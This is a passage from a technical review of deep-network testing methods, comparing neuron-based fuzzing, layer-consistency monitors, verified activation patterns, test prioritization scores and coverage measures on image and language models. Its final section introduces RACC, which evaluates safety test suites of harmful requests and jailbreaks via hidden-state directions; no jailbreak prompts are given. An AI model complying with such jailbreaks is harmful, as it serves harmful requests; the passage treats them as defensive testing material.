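2. For the seed and for its altered copy, estimate how much each neuron contributes to the prediction. NSGen uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the neuron's effect on the output as a blank image gradually turns into the actual one. Keep the top neuron in each of five or ten layers.
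3. Put the descriptions into a sentence of the form "a photo of … with …". Predicted class names fill the first gap and the neurons' descriptions fill the second. This sentence is what Huang and colleagues call a decision path.
4. Turn both sentences into vectors with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. If the two vectors are less similar than a threshold, keep the altered copy and return it to the pool.

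A tester can interpret such a path more easily than a list of neuron numbers. If the top descriptions for a cockatoo change from crests and feathers to stripes, the tester has a hypothesis about what went wrong. But each description summarises the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and the neuron may respond to something else in the image being tested. Integrated gradients also estimate a neuron's contribution without disabling it, so the hypothesis still needs testing.

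The fuzzing results are harder to interpret because the sentence contains the predicted classes. If a copy's prediction changes from "dog" to "cat", its sentence changes even if the same neurons still rank highest. NSGen therefore selects partly for changed predictions, so its fault counts alone do not show how much the neurons contribute.

For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 8,075 of the 10,000 images that NSGen kept were failures, compared with 5,010 for NLC, the coverage measure based on the spread of a whole layer. On ImageNet, the counts were 9,815 and 6,651. NSGen barely led on CIFAR-100, with 9,653 failures compared with 9,320 for a distance threshold like TensorFuzz's. Huang and colleagues say that they strictly followed the set-up of Yuan and colleagues, whose counts for NLC with a ResNet were higher than NSGen's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two sets of NLC counts therefore differ by more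 than NSGen's lead over NLC, though differently trained models may explain the difference.

The choice of text model mattered even more. With BERT instead of CLIP, NSGen found on average 8,640 fewer failures on ImageNet, although the model under test and its neurons were the same. This may be because BERT gives the two sentences very similar vectors, so few copies fall below the threshold.

### Layers that disagree with the prediction

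SelfChecker, which Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues introduced in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), looks for the layers rather than the neurons involved in a mistake. This monitor raises an alarm when the hidden-layer activations are inconsistent with the network's final prediction.

For each layer and class, SelfChecker estimates how densely that class's training vectors lie around the new input's vector, much as likelihood-based surprise does. The class with the highest density is that layer's inferred class. The classes inferred from early layers are often wrong even when the model is right, so SelfChecker uses separate validation images to select which layers to use for each predicted class. If most of the selected layers have an inferred class that differs from the prediction, SelfChecker raises an alarm, and it can suggest another class.

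Even when the last hidden layer represents a 4 as a typical 9, an earlier layer may still place it among the 4s. SelfChecker could therefore catch some mistakes that measuring surprise in a late layer would miss, perhaps including the images that Sabour and colleagues matched to a guide image.

In tests on four image datasets, SelfChecker raised an alarm for 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. The usefulness of these alarms depends on the model's accuracy. At these rates, 10,000 inputs would produce about 303 correct alarms and 194 false ones if the model had a 5% error rate, but about 61 correct alarms and 202 false ones if it had a 1% error rate.

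A disagreement between layers predicts failure and gives a rough location for it. If the inferred class is 4 up to the third layer and 9 from the fourth, the evidence for a 4 was still easy to find in the third layer. In a network whose layers simply follow one another, restoring any complete layer's values from a correctly classified seed brings back the seed's answer, because every later value depends only on that layer. This test therefore can't confirm the location, and the tester has to restore only part of a layer to learn more about where the change happened.

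### Neuron states that guarantee an answer

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) look for places where a decision cannot break, whereas the tools so far look for places where it does. They use neural activation patterns, which are neuron states that most inputs of a class share. To find the pattern for a class, the tester marks a neuron as "on" if it is active for nearly all training images of the class, marks it as "off" if it is inactive for nearly all of them, and leaves it unmarked otherwise. An input follows the pattern if every marked neuron is in its required state.

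A verifier, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, then checks whether any input that follows the pattern can get a different answer. As in the search for MC/DC pairs, fixing neuron states simplifies the calculation by leaving fewer cases to check.

The two-neuron model has such a pattern for class A, with h₁ on and h₂ off. Whatever the exact inputs, h₁ is then above zero and h₂ is zero, so the answer must be A. No number of tests could establish this, because each test checks only one input. If both neurons are on, the answer can be A, as for (0.9, 0.6), or B, as for (0.7, 0.75). Falling outside the pattern doesn't mean a decision is fragile, though, since the answer for (0.9, 0.6) is far from changing.

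Geng and colleagues report that the patterns they could verify on MNIST covered 84% of the data. Verification usually covers much less, only a small neighbourhood around one image, and most new images of the same class fall outside it. The proof guarantees which label the model will give, but not that the label is correct, so an image of a 9 that follows the verified pattern for 4 is certain to be misclassified. For a large network, the verifier may also run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

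A tester with a failing pair can use patterns to decide which neurons to examine. If the seed follows a verified pattern and the copy gets a different answer, at least one marked neuron must have changed state. The marked neurons that changed state are candidates for the restoring test, and there may be far fewer of them than neurons whose values changed.

### Does retraining repair the cause?

Most of these papers also retrain the model on the tests they generate and report that it becomes more accurate or harder to attack. This shows that the tests are useful training data, but it would support the claim about particular neurons only if tests aimed at those neurons improved the model more than other tests of similar variety and difficulty.

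In the most informative comparison, Guo and colleagues added SUNTest's images to the original training data, trained the models for five more rounds, and measured their accuracy on mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images. They then repeated this with parts of the method changed. The table gives the average accuracy gain across eight models and five mixtures.

| What guided the search | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
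|---|---|
| Suspicious neurons and distance from earlier failures | 13.06 |
| Suspicious neurons only | 12.78 |
| Distance from earlier failures only | 12.74 |
| Randomly chosen neurons and distance from earlier failures | 11.45 |

Targeting random neurons still gave 88% of the full gain. Targeting suspicious neurons was better by 1.6 points, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the targeting works. But leaving neurons out of the score reduced the gain by only 0.3 points. Increasing the activation of random neurons seems to misdirect the search, which makes suspicious neurons look more valuable than they are. Nearly all of the gain came from adding varied, altered images to the training data.

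On some models, the gain also came with lower accuracy on ordinary images. For VGG19 on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by 22.03 points on purely adversarial images but by only 1.66 points on the set with 80% ordinary images. The adversarial fifth of that set should have added about 4.4 points, so accuracy on the ordinary images must have fallen by roughly 3 points. The other mixtures imply a similar loss. The same calculation for DLFuzz's images gives almost no change on ordinary images. Retraining with SUNTest's images apparently made the model better on altered images but worse on ordinary ones, which is not what one would expect from correcting a specific fault.

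DeepSensor's results support the idea of a repair slightly more. Jin and colleagues retrained each model on 500 ordinary images and 500 generated ones. In every case, DeepSensor's images protected the model against attacks at least as well as PGD's images did, and better against DeepFool and JSMA. They also raised CLEVER, an estimate of how far an input can move before its class changes, about three times as much as the other testing tools' images did. DeepSensor's images led to more kinds of wrong answer, so either their variety or the neurons they excited could explain these gains.

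A tester can check more directly whether retraining has repaired the faulty part of the decision. Before retraining, the tester runs the altered input from each of a set of failing pairs with the suspected neurons set to the values they had on the seed, and records how often the right answer returns. After retraining, the tester tries new seeds with an alteration that the added images did not contain, such as a change of contrast if they contained only rotations. If restoring the neurons corrected the failures before retraining, and failures of the same kind are now rarer under the new alteration too, the retraining has probably changed the faulty part. If the model improves only on rotations, it has learned to handle rotated images but still has the weakness.

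## Whether activation comparisons find more failures than simpler methods

Restoring neurons one at a time is worthwhile for a tester who wants to know why a decision went wrong, but there are much simpler ways to find as many mistakes as possible with a few hundred labels. DeepGini needs only the final probabilities, so an activation comparison has to find more failures than DeepGini does, or different ones, to justify reading the hidden layers.

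### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison requires all the methods to choose from the same candidates, with the same labels and budget. Which method wins can also depend on the metric. APFD, the most common one, scores the whole ranking, including the part that nobody will label. Suppose 1,000 candidates contain 100 errors. Method A puts 50 errors in the first 50 places and the other 50 at an average position of 600. Method B spreads all 100 evenly over the first 300 places. APFD is 0.69 for A and 0.85 for B, but a tester who labels the first 50 candidates finds 50 errors with A and about 17 with B.

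Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, therefore use test relative coverage, which is

(errors among the selected inputs) ÷ min(number of selected inputs, number of errors among all candidates)

If there are 500 errors in all, a selection of 100 inputs with 80 errors scores 0.80. The measure equals the fault detection rate when the budget is no larger than the total number of errors. A selection of 1,000 inputs with 400 errors also scores 0.80, because it could have contained at most 500.

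The candidates should include natural errors as well as artificial ones, and the experiment should cover several training runs of each network, not just repeated selections on one trained copy. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated every experiment five times, but on ready-trained models. DeepGini always gives the same ranking for a fixed model and fixed candidates, so these repeats don't show whether training the model again would change the result.

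A count of errors can also mislead, because a hundred misclassified images may all stem from the same weakness. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) estimates the number of distinct faults with a method from earlier work. The method extracts each misclassified image's features with VGG-16, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and groups images that lie close together. Each group counts as one fault, and a test set detects that fault if it contains at least one image from the group. The count is only an estimate, because the grouping depends on which images have similar VGG-16 features.

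Finally, some methods use much more information than others. Surprise needs the training data, and a learned selector needs examples of the model's mistakes. If such a method does better, the reason may be the extra information rather than the activations.

### Neuron coverage as a target

The best-known criticism of activation-based testing targets neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a term to two standard adversarial attacks, CW and PGD, to favor images that spread a layer's activation evenly over its neurons. Increasing the weight of this term usually raises coverage. They used the modified attacks to make 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight models, and checked whether suites with higher coverage were better.

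They judged the suites in three ways. They measured defect detection as the share of images the model got wrong, and naturalness with two automatic scores that compare images through the features of another network. They also measured how evenly the model's predictions were spread over the classes, since every suite started with equal numbers of images from each class. For each of these, they calculated 64 correlations with coverage, using different models, attacks and thresholds.

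| Quality of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. Their evidence is clearest for naturalness. For defects, the average correlation was between −0.08 and 0.10 in seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, which suggests no consistent relationship rather than a harmful one. For the spread of predictions, only a third of the correlations were negative. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that they found a lack of correlation, not causation.

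The most negative correlation for defects, −0.83, came from DenseNet-121 with a threshold of 0. The network's coverage at that threshold was already 96.5%, and the added term raised it by at most 0.06% of that value, so the correlation is based on almost no variation in coverage. ResNet-56 was an exception in the other direction, with five of its six correlations at thresholds of 0.2 or more falling between 0.52 and 0.59. These still count against coverage in the paper's tally because the hypothesis required a correlation of at least 0.7.

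The design also puts coverage at a disadvantage. The attack has to spread activation as well as cause an error, and putting more weight on spreading activation makes errors harder to cause. The average success rate fell from 65% with a weight of 0 to 53% with a weight of 1 and 35% with a weight of 100,000. The added term also makes each image activate its neurons evenly, whereas a test set can raise coverage by including images that activate different neurons.

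The criticism therefore applies most directly to generators that try to increase neuron coverage, such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz. It may also apply to fuzzers that keep inputs for activating new neurons, although these alter images by other means. It doesn't apply to surprise, neuron sensitivity or searches towards a guide image, because none of these rewards an input for the number of neurons it activates. NLC, which measures the spread of a whole layer's outputs, came later and would need to be tested separately.

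### Surprise compared with final probabilities

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with surprise coverage on an unaltered test set. DeepGini reached an APFD of 0.984, while the likelihood and distance versions of surprise coverage both reached 0.658. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison and confirmed that DeepGini performed better. They also found that ranking inputs by raw surprise scores worked better than ranking them by surprise coverage.

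Ranking tests by surprise coverage discards most of the information in their surprise scores. The program repeatedly picks a test whose score falls in a bin that no earlier pick has reached, so an ordinary image can rank near the top merely because it is the first from its bin. Once every reachable bin has a test, the remaining order does not depend on surprise. Li and colleagues ranked tests by coverage in this way, and their class-by-class version of distance-based surprise had an APFD between 49.3% and 50.5% on every set they tried, about the same as a random order. These results are not evidence against ranking by the raw score, which was almost level with DeepGini on MNIST when Liu and colleagues tested it.

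The MetaSel experiments are more informative because they include raw surprise. They use fine-tuned models, which developers train on a large dataset and then a little further on a smaller one from new conditions. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues fine-tuned networks on four image datasets with seven kinds of corruption, such as noise and contrast changes, at three strengths. They excluded models that remained inaccurate after fine-tuning, which left 68.

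MetaSel is a small network that estimates the chance that a fine-tuned model makes a mistake on an input. For each input, it receives the final scores before softmax from the original and fine-tuned models, the differences between these scores, and whether the two predictions agree. It also receives a measure, from each model, of how well the input fits that model's training data. A change in the scores suggests that fine-tuning has shifted a nearby decision boundary, where mistakes are more likely. MetaSel therefore compares two models on one input rather than the hidden activations of two inputs.

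At medium strength, MetaSel did better than all ten competitors in 89 of 92 cases and tied with the best one in the other three. The cases covered 23 models, each with four budgets from 1% to 10% of the candidates. The runners-up are more relevant to whether activation comparisons find more failures than simpler methods.

| Best competitor | What it uses | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-model | Outputs of the model and five separately trained copies | 43 |
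| DATIS | Labels of the nearest training inputs in a hidden layer | 27 |
| NNS | Outputs, averaged with those of similar candidates | 15 |
| DeepGini, highest probability or margin | Outputs | 6 |
| TestRank | Final scores and similar inputs | 1 |
| LSA, DSA or MDSA | Hidden-layer distance from the training data | 0 |

Methods that use only outputs were the best competitors in 49 cases, and methods that also compare inputs with their neighbours were the best in 43. Surprise never came first among the competitors, even in its raw form. But DATIS, which came first in 27 cases, is a close relative of surprise. The main difference is that it looks at the true labels of several neighbours instead of measuring the distance to one. Each of the nearest training inputs supports its own label with a weight of

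e^(−distance² ÷ τ)

where τ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The score is the support for the strongest other class divided by the support for the predicted class. Suppose τ is 1 and the three nearest training inputs are a 9 at a squared distance of 1, and two 4s at squared distances of 1 and 2. If the model predicts 9, the support for 9 is 0.37 and the support for 4 is 0.50. The score is therefore 1.37, and the input belongs near the top of the list.

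MetaSel's reported average improvements of 28% to 33% over the best competitor are shares of the gap between the competitor's score and a perfect score, so the actual difference in scores is smaller. For example, if a competitor scores 0.90 and MetaSel scores 0.93, the improvement is 30%. MetaSel also learns from thousands of labelled images from the new conditions, which DeepGini does not need. All the new conditions were artificial corruptions, so the results may not carry over to a new camera or hospital.

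Computing time is a weaker objection to surprise than it used to be. Ranking the MNIST candidates took 165 seconds with the distance version of surprise, 1.08 seconds with the Mahalanobis version and 1.16 seconds with DeepGini. On ResNet-152, the Mahalanobis version took 48 seconds and DeepGini took 27.

### When the probabilities are enough

Output-based selection works well when most mistakes occur near a decision boundary and the model spreads its probabilities there. In such cases, the exact formula hardly matters. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between the softmax-based measures. Li and colleagues found much the same, and in their 18 experiments the APFD of DeepGini never differed by more than 0.06 points from that of ranking by the highest probability alone.

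With two classes, DeepGini, the highest probability and the margin between the top two probabilities always rank inputs in the same order, because all three depend only on the larger probability. With three classes they can disagree. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest probability, but DeepGini prioritizes the second, which scores 0.625 against 0.5, and the margin prioritizes the first, because its top two classes tie. Such disagreements are evidently too rare in practice to change the overall ranking much.

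Softmax also discards information. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so DeepGini gives the same value for scores of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10). Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give this kind of loss as a reason to use the final scores instead. They also tried adding image features from a separate VGG-16 network to MetaSel, but this did not improve it. The final scores may already contain much of the useful information, although the hidden layers of the model under test could still contain more of it than the VGG-16 features do.

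The output probabilities fail to flag errors when the model is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues tested this on six models with unaltered inputs, corrupted inputs, and an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs. The table compares the APFD (in per cent) of their own method, DuFP, which uses hidden-layer activations, with that of the best of four output-based scores in each case.

| Dataset | Unaltered: outputs | Unaltered: DuFP | Corrupted: outputs | Corrupted: DuFP | Adversarial: outputs | Adversarial: DuFP |
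|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9 | 87.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 52.0 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 88.8 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 90.0 | 50.4 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| AG News (text) | 85.1 | 86.3 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| DBPedia (text) | 90.8 | 95.6 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 84.7 |

On the attacked small images, the output-based scores are close to chance, presumably because many attacks make the model give wrong answers with high confidence. DuFP still gets some information from the hidden layer. Its average lead is 6.4 points on the adversarial sets, compared with 2.2 on unaltered inputs and 1.3 on corrupted ones.

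A one-point gain in APFD means that errors appear earlier in the list by an average of 1% of its length. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, DuFP's one-point lead moves the average error forward by about 100 places. A perfect ranking of these images would score 90.2%, because the model gets 19.7% of them wrong. The best output-based score covers 69% of the distance from chance to a perfect ranking, and DuFP covers 72%.

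The largest gain on unaltered data is on DBPedia, a set of Wikipedia entries that a BERT model sorts into 14 classes with 99% accuracy. DuFP leads by nearly five points, and the ranking part of DATIS does slightly better, with 95.7%. So, at least for this model, the neighbours can be a much better guide than the probabilities to mistakes on unaltered data.

One of the simplest activation scores, which ranks inputs by the number of neurons they activate, reached 69.4% on adversarially attacked SVHN images, more than any other method. It had already scored 67.0% on the unaltered SVHN images, so it came first mainly because the other methods got worse. On unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, it scored only 31.9%, well below a random order.

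### How much the hidden layer adds

DuFP combines an ambiguity score and an atypicality score. Ambiguity is high when an input is almost as close to another class as to the predicted one. Atypicality is high when the input is far from the predicted class, even if no other class is nearby. The model's outputs can indicate ambiguity but are less suited to detecting atypicality, since a model may make a high-confidence prediction for an input unlike anything in its training data.

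1. Record the activation vectors of all training inputs in the last hidden layer, scale each vector to length 1, and group the vectors by true class.
2. For a new input, find its distance r to the k-th nearest vector in each class. The setting for k depends on the size of the dataset. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it works out at about seven.
3. Estimate how densely each class surrounds the input. In a layer with d values, the density is proportional to 1/r^d.
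4. Compute ambiguity as the estimated probability of the strongest other class divided by that of the predicted class, and atypicality as 1 divided by the density of the predicted class.
5. Take the logarithm of both scores, rescale each to run from 0 to 1 over the candidates, and add them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

If the classes are equally large, the ambiguity score is

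(r for the predicted class ÷ r for the strongest other class)^d

Taking logarithms and rescaling removes d, so ambiguity ranks inputs by the ratio of the two distances. This ratio is nearly the same as the modified DSA that Ouyang and colleagues tested, which measures both distances from the new input. DuFP's success therefore also supports the idea behind surprise, even though the surprise methods in the same experiments did little better than chance after they were converted to coverage.

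Suppose one input is 0.4 from its predicted class and 0.5 from the next class, and a second input is 0.9 and 1.8 away. Ambiguity, the ratio of the two distances, is 0.8 for the first input and 0.5 for the second, so it ranks the first input higher. Atypicality ranks the second input higher because that input is farther from its predicted class. If the rescaled ambiguity and atypicality scores are 0.9 and 0.3 for the first input, and 0.5 and 1.0 for the second, then weights of 0.8 on ambiguity and 0.2 on atypicality give totals of 0.78 and 0.60.

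Li and colleagues varied the weights and found that a mixture usually worked better than either score alone, with ambiguity contributing more than atypicality. For ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes and fewer training images per class, the best weight for atypicality on validation data was only 0.01. But both scores come from the hidden layer, so changing the weights does not show how much that layer adds to the information in the outputs. Adding atypicality to DeepGini would test this more directly and take little extra work.

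Neighbours in the hidden layer are not a reliable replacement for the network's output probabilities. The ranking part of DATIS scored higher than DeepGini in only four of the 18 experiments, three of them on adversarial sets. DuFP's consistent lead must therefore come from its particular way of using the neighbours.

These experiments are also one of the few independent tests of NSS, and it did poorly. On the four unaltered image sets, NSS scored between 53.4% and 67.4%, while DeepGini scored between 77.2% and 88.7%. NSS was also behind on all four corrupted sets, and led only on the adversarial versions of the three small-image datasets. In the original experiments, NSS found far more errors than DeepGini among the top 5% of altered images. Both results can be correct because APFD measures the whole ranking, but a tester cannot assume that this advantage extends to ordinary inputs.

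Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, combine outputs and hidden layers in a different way and count distinct faults. CAFD is a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to estimate the chance of a mistake. It learns from the mistakes that the network makes on its own training data. Its features are of three kinds:

- the network's prediction, probabilities, final scores and DeepGini score
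- the support for the prediction among the nearest training inputs in the last hidden layer, calculated much as in DATIS
- the failure rates of ten concepts that fit the image, such as an object or a colour

To get the last of these, CAFD converts the image's hidden activations into the coordinates of CLIP, the model trained on pictures and captions, and finds the ten closest phrases. A phrase's failure rate is the share of training images matching that phrase that the network misclassifies. If 200 training images match "snow" and the network misclassifies 30 of them, the rate is 15%. The concept feature therefore also depends on the hidden layers of the model under test.

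The table gives the number of distinct faults found, divided by the budget or by the total number of faults, whichever is smaller.

| Dataset | Budget | CAFD | DATIS | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet | 1% | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
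| ImageNet | 10% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, a tester would find about 75 distinct faults with CAFD, 68 with DATIS and 61 with DeepGini. The neighbours help on their own here, since DATIS leads DeepGini at all six budgets. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have many more classes, DATIS never beats DeepGini. CAFD leads in every comparison, beating DeepGini by an average of 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 6 points on the other two.

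Only part of this lead can come from the hidden layers, because CAFD also uses the final scores and learns from known mistakes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report that the neighbour and concept features were the most influential, judging by the size of their regression weights, and two other ways of ranking the features agreed. But a weight also depends on its feature's scale and overlap with other features. The researchers do not report how many faults CAFD finds without each feature, which would show how much the hidden layers add. They left surprise out of the comparison because of earlier results.

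### Predicting what a whole test set will find

A developer with an unlabelled test set may want to know whether it is good enough before paying to label it. TEASMA estimates the share of a network's distinct faults that a test set will detect. It draws many subsets of different sizes from the labelled training data and computes each subset's adequacy score, such as surprise coverage, and the share of faults it detects. It then fits a curve relating the two and uses it to predict the share for a new test set from that set's score.

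Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried four adequacy scores on seven networks and six image datasets. Mutation score is the number of slightly changed copies of the trained network that misclassify at least one test input that the original classifies correctly. Input Distribution Coverage uses a separate model, not the network under test, to compress each image into a few coordinates, and measures how many combinations of coordinate ranges the tests reach.

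| Adequacy score | What it reads | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | Outputs of the network and its changed copies | 0.09 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | Hidden activations | 0.17 |
| Input Distribution Coverage | Images only | 0.18 |

The error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1, so when surprise coverage is used to predict the percentage of faults a test set detects, the prediction is typically off by about 17 percentage points. Likelihood-based surprise coverage did not give accurate predictions. Using the network's hidden layers reduced the error by only one percentage point compared with a measure that does not use the network, while comparing outputs halved the error.

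The correlations in the paper look better than these errors, with an R² of at least 0.90 between predicted and actual shares for surprise coverage (1 would be a perfect linear fit). But larger subsets cover more bins and contain more faults, so coverage and faults would rise together even if surprise had no special connection with faults. The predictions should therefore be compared with ones based on test-set size alone. The curves also differed greatly between networks, so the same coverage figure can reflect a less thorough test set for one network than for another.

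### Searching for the boundary without hidden layers

Tools that generate test inputs by comparing activations also have alternatives. Mimicry, the 2025 tool from the LATTE experiments, searches a generative model's latent space for inputs near a decision boundary, without needing the hidden layers of the model under test.

Finding a boundary takes little more than the model's answers. Suppose a generator can turn an image of a 4 into an image of a 9 by moving along a straight line in its latent space, and the model's answer changes once on the way. A tester can try the middle of the line, keep the half where the answer changes, and repeat. Ten runs of the model locate the change to within a thousandth of the line. Hidden activations could help the tester choose a better line, but this search doesn't require them.

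Like DeepGini, this kind of search tends to miss confident mistakes. Generators that match the activations of another class target those mistakes. The LATTE experiments compared Mimicry only with other tools that search a latent space, so they don't show which approach finds more valid failures for the same number of model runs.

### Unusable inputs and inflated scores

Riccio and Tonella found invalid images and changed labels among generated tests. Excluding these tests can reverse a ranking of tools. For example, if one generator reports 2,000 failures and another reports 1,000, but people reject 60% of the first set and 10% of the second, the first has 800 failures left and the second has 900.

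Abbasishahkoo and colleagues point out that invalid inputs also inflate coverage, because measures such as neuron coverage do not distinguish them from valid ones. Input Distribution Coverage avoids some of this inflation by first removing images that do not resemble the training data.

Such a filter can also reject suitable inputs. MetaSel uses a similar check to decide which images from the original conditions are close enough to the new ones to serve as extra training examples. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues deliberately set its threshold to accept 95% of suitable images and reject the other 5%. The rejected images may be useful to a tester, because a model might fail on an unusual but readable digit.

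Automatic naturalness scores cannot replace human judgment either. One of the two scores that Harel-Canada and colleagues used compares two sets of images by their average features and by how those features vary together. The features are 2,048 values from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and 100 images per suite is a small sample for estimating how so many values vary together. Harel-Canada and colleagues left MNIST out of this part of the study because the scores do not suit handwritten digits.

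Generative models trained on a task's images can keep test images realistic, but a realistic image may no longer match its original label. If a search turns a 4 into a convincing 9, the test wrongly counts the answer 9 as a failure. The image passes a distribution check, gets a good naturalness score and has the activations of an ordinary 9. To catch the mistake, a person has to label the image without seeing the seed.

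## Comparing hidden states in language models

The methods so far mostly compare images of one fixed size. A language model instead reads text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute a vector, called a hidden state, for each token in each layer. Llama-2-7b, a model with seven billion parameters (trained weights), has 32 layers and 4,096 values per hidden state. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces 640 vectors, or about 2.6 million values, and each further token adds 32 vectors that have no counterpart in the shorter prompt.

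For text, paraphrases replace rotated images, because rewording a question should not change the right answer. Paraphrases are harder to control than rotations, which a tester can limit to a few degrees. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives an example of prompts with the same meaning that share no words and differ greatly in length. A paraphrase can also change the meaning by accident, just as a generated image can no longer match its seed's label.

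Failures are also harder to define, because answers are open-ended and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an experiment with 42 models and 30 prompts, each with four paraphrases. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between answers averaged 0.821 for the same prompt and 0.781 for different wordings of it. A changed answer is therefore evidence of a fragile decision only if it differs from the original answer more than repeated answers to the original prompt differ from each other.

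### Last token, average or aligned tokens

The simplest way to compare two prompts of different lengths is to compare only the hidden states of their last tokens. In a model that generates text, each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole prompt. But the model uses this state mainly to predict the next token. If the answers to two prompts both begin with "The", the prompts' last states may be similar even though the answers differ later.

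Averaging the states of all tokens also gives one vector per prompt, but it can hide a strong reaction to a single word, especially in a long prompt. Suppose a neuron has values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for three tokens. With a threshold of 0.75, the neuron is active for the second token, but it counts as inactive after averaging because its mean value is 0.4.

Comparing two prompts' hidden states token by token preserves the detail at each position, provided the tokens correspond. If the tester replaces the fifth word of a sentence with a one-token synonym, the states before that word are identical in both versions, and the tester can follow the change from there. A misspelling may break the alignment by splitting a word into several tokens. Paraphrases with no words in common have no obvious alignment.

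### Neuron coverage on transformers

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, averaged activations over tokens to test seven coverage measures on transformers. They used ALBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters. The six tasks were four classification tasks (news topics, sentiment, matching questions, and whether one sentence follows from another), translation and summarisation. They asked whether coverage responds to errors, reflects the variety of the texts, reflects the balance of classes, and helps a generator find failures.

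To answer the question about errors, they took 5,000 correctly classified texts and made two sets of altered copies. The first set had small changes to characters or words that left the prediction unchanged. The second came from attacks that altered each text until the prediction changed. Any new text can raise coverage, so the first set serves as a baseline for the second. The table shows the average change in coverage for GPT-2 and LLaMA, the models that only generate text from left to right.

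| Measure | Harmless copies added | Error-causing copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | +0.019 | +0.041 |
| Multisection, 100 sections | +0.038 | +0.042 |
| Boundary | +0.216 | +0.221 |
| Strong activation | +0.218 | +0.226 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 |

NLC falls because the copies lie close to texts already in the set, which reduces the set's overall spread. Across all measures and types of model, Ren and colleagues put the average extra gain from errors at 0.32 percentage points in one place and 0.28 in another, while the figures in their table average 0.23, all of which are tiny. The effect was larger for plain neuron coverage at the high threshold, where errors more than doubled the gain. But an attack keeps altering a text until the answer changes, so its copies may simply contain more changes than the harmless ones.

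Coverage was better at measuring variety. A set of 5,000 different texts should score higher than sets made of many altered copies of a few texts, and a larger set of copies should score higher than a smaller one. The measures gave this order in 44 of the 55 cases in the tables. They also scored texts from two classes above texts from one, and more texts from one class above fewer, in 30 of 33 cases. A tester could therefore use coverage to notice that a test set is repetitive, but not to tell whether it contains errors.

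Ren and colleagues generated new texts from 1,000 seed texts with a coverage-guided fuzzing loop that replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words. The table shows how many of 10,000 new texts changed a classifier's answer and how long the guidance took.

| Guidance | Failures | Time for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
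| Strong activation | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

At its rate of 15.89%, the unguided search would need about 12,870 texts to find 2,045 failures. It would have to test the extra 2,870 texts at eleven per second to finish within those 265 seconds, which is probably feasible for short texts and models of this size. Coverage may therefore save little or no time. As with TensorFuzz, part of the gain may also come from altering the same text several times. The unguided search apparently didn't do this, and repeated changes make it more likely that the text's meaning changes.

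On translation and summarisation, guiding the changes with all three measures lowered BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference text, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes. The guidance took over two hours. A lower BLEU score also indicates a failure only if the reference is still correct for the altered text.

### RACC and directions in the hidden states

Much of what a language model's neurons respond to is unrelated to the failures a tester is looking for. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces single neurons with a few directions in the hidden states. It uses these directions to judge safety test suites, which contain requests the model should refuse and jailbreaks, prompts that get the model to comply with such requests anyway.

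1. Run the model on a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts that cover the kinds of harm of interest. Record hidden states from layers 15 to 18 of 32.
2. For each layer, subtract the average vector μ. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and keep the top 64 directions.
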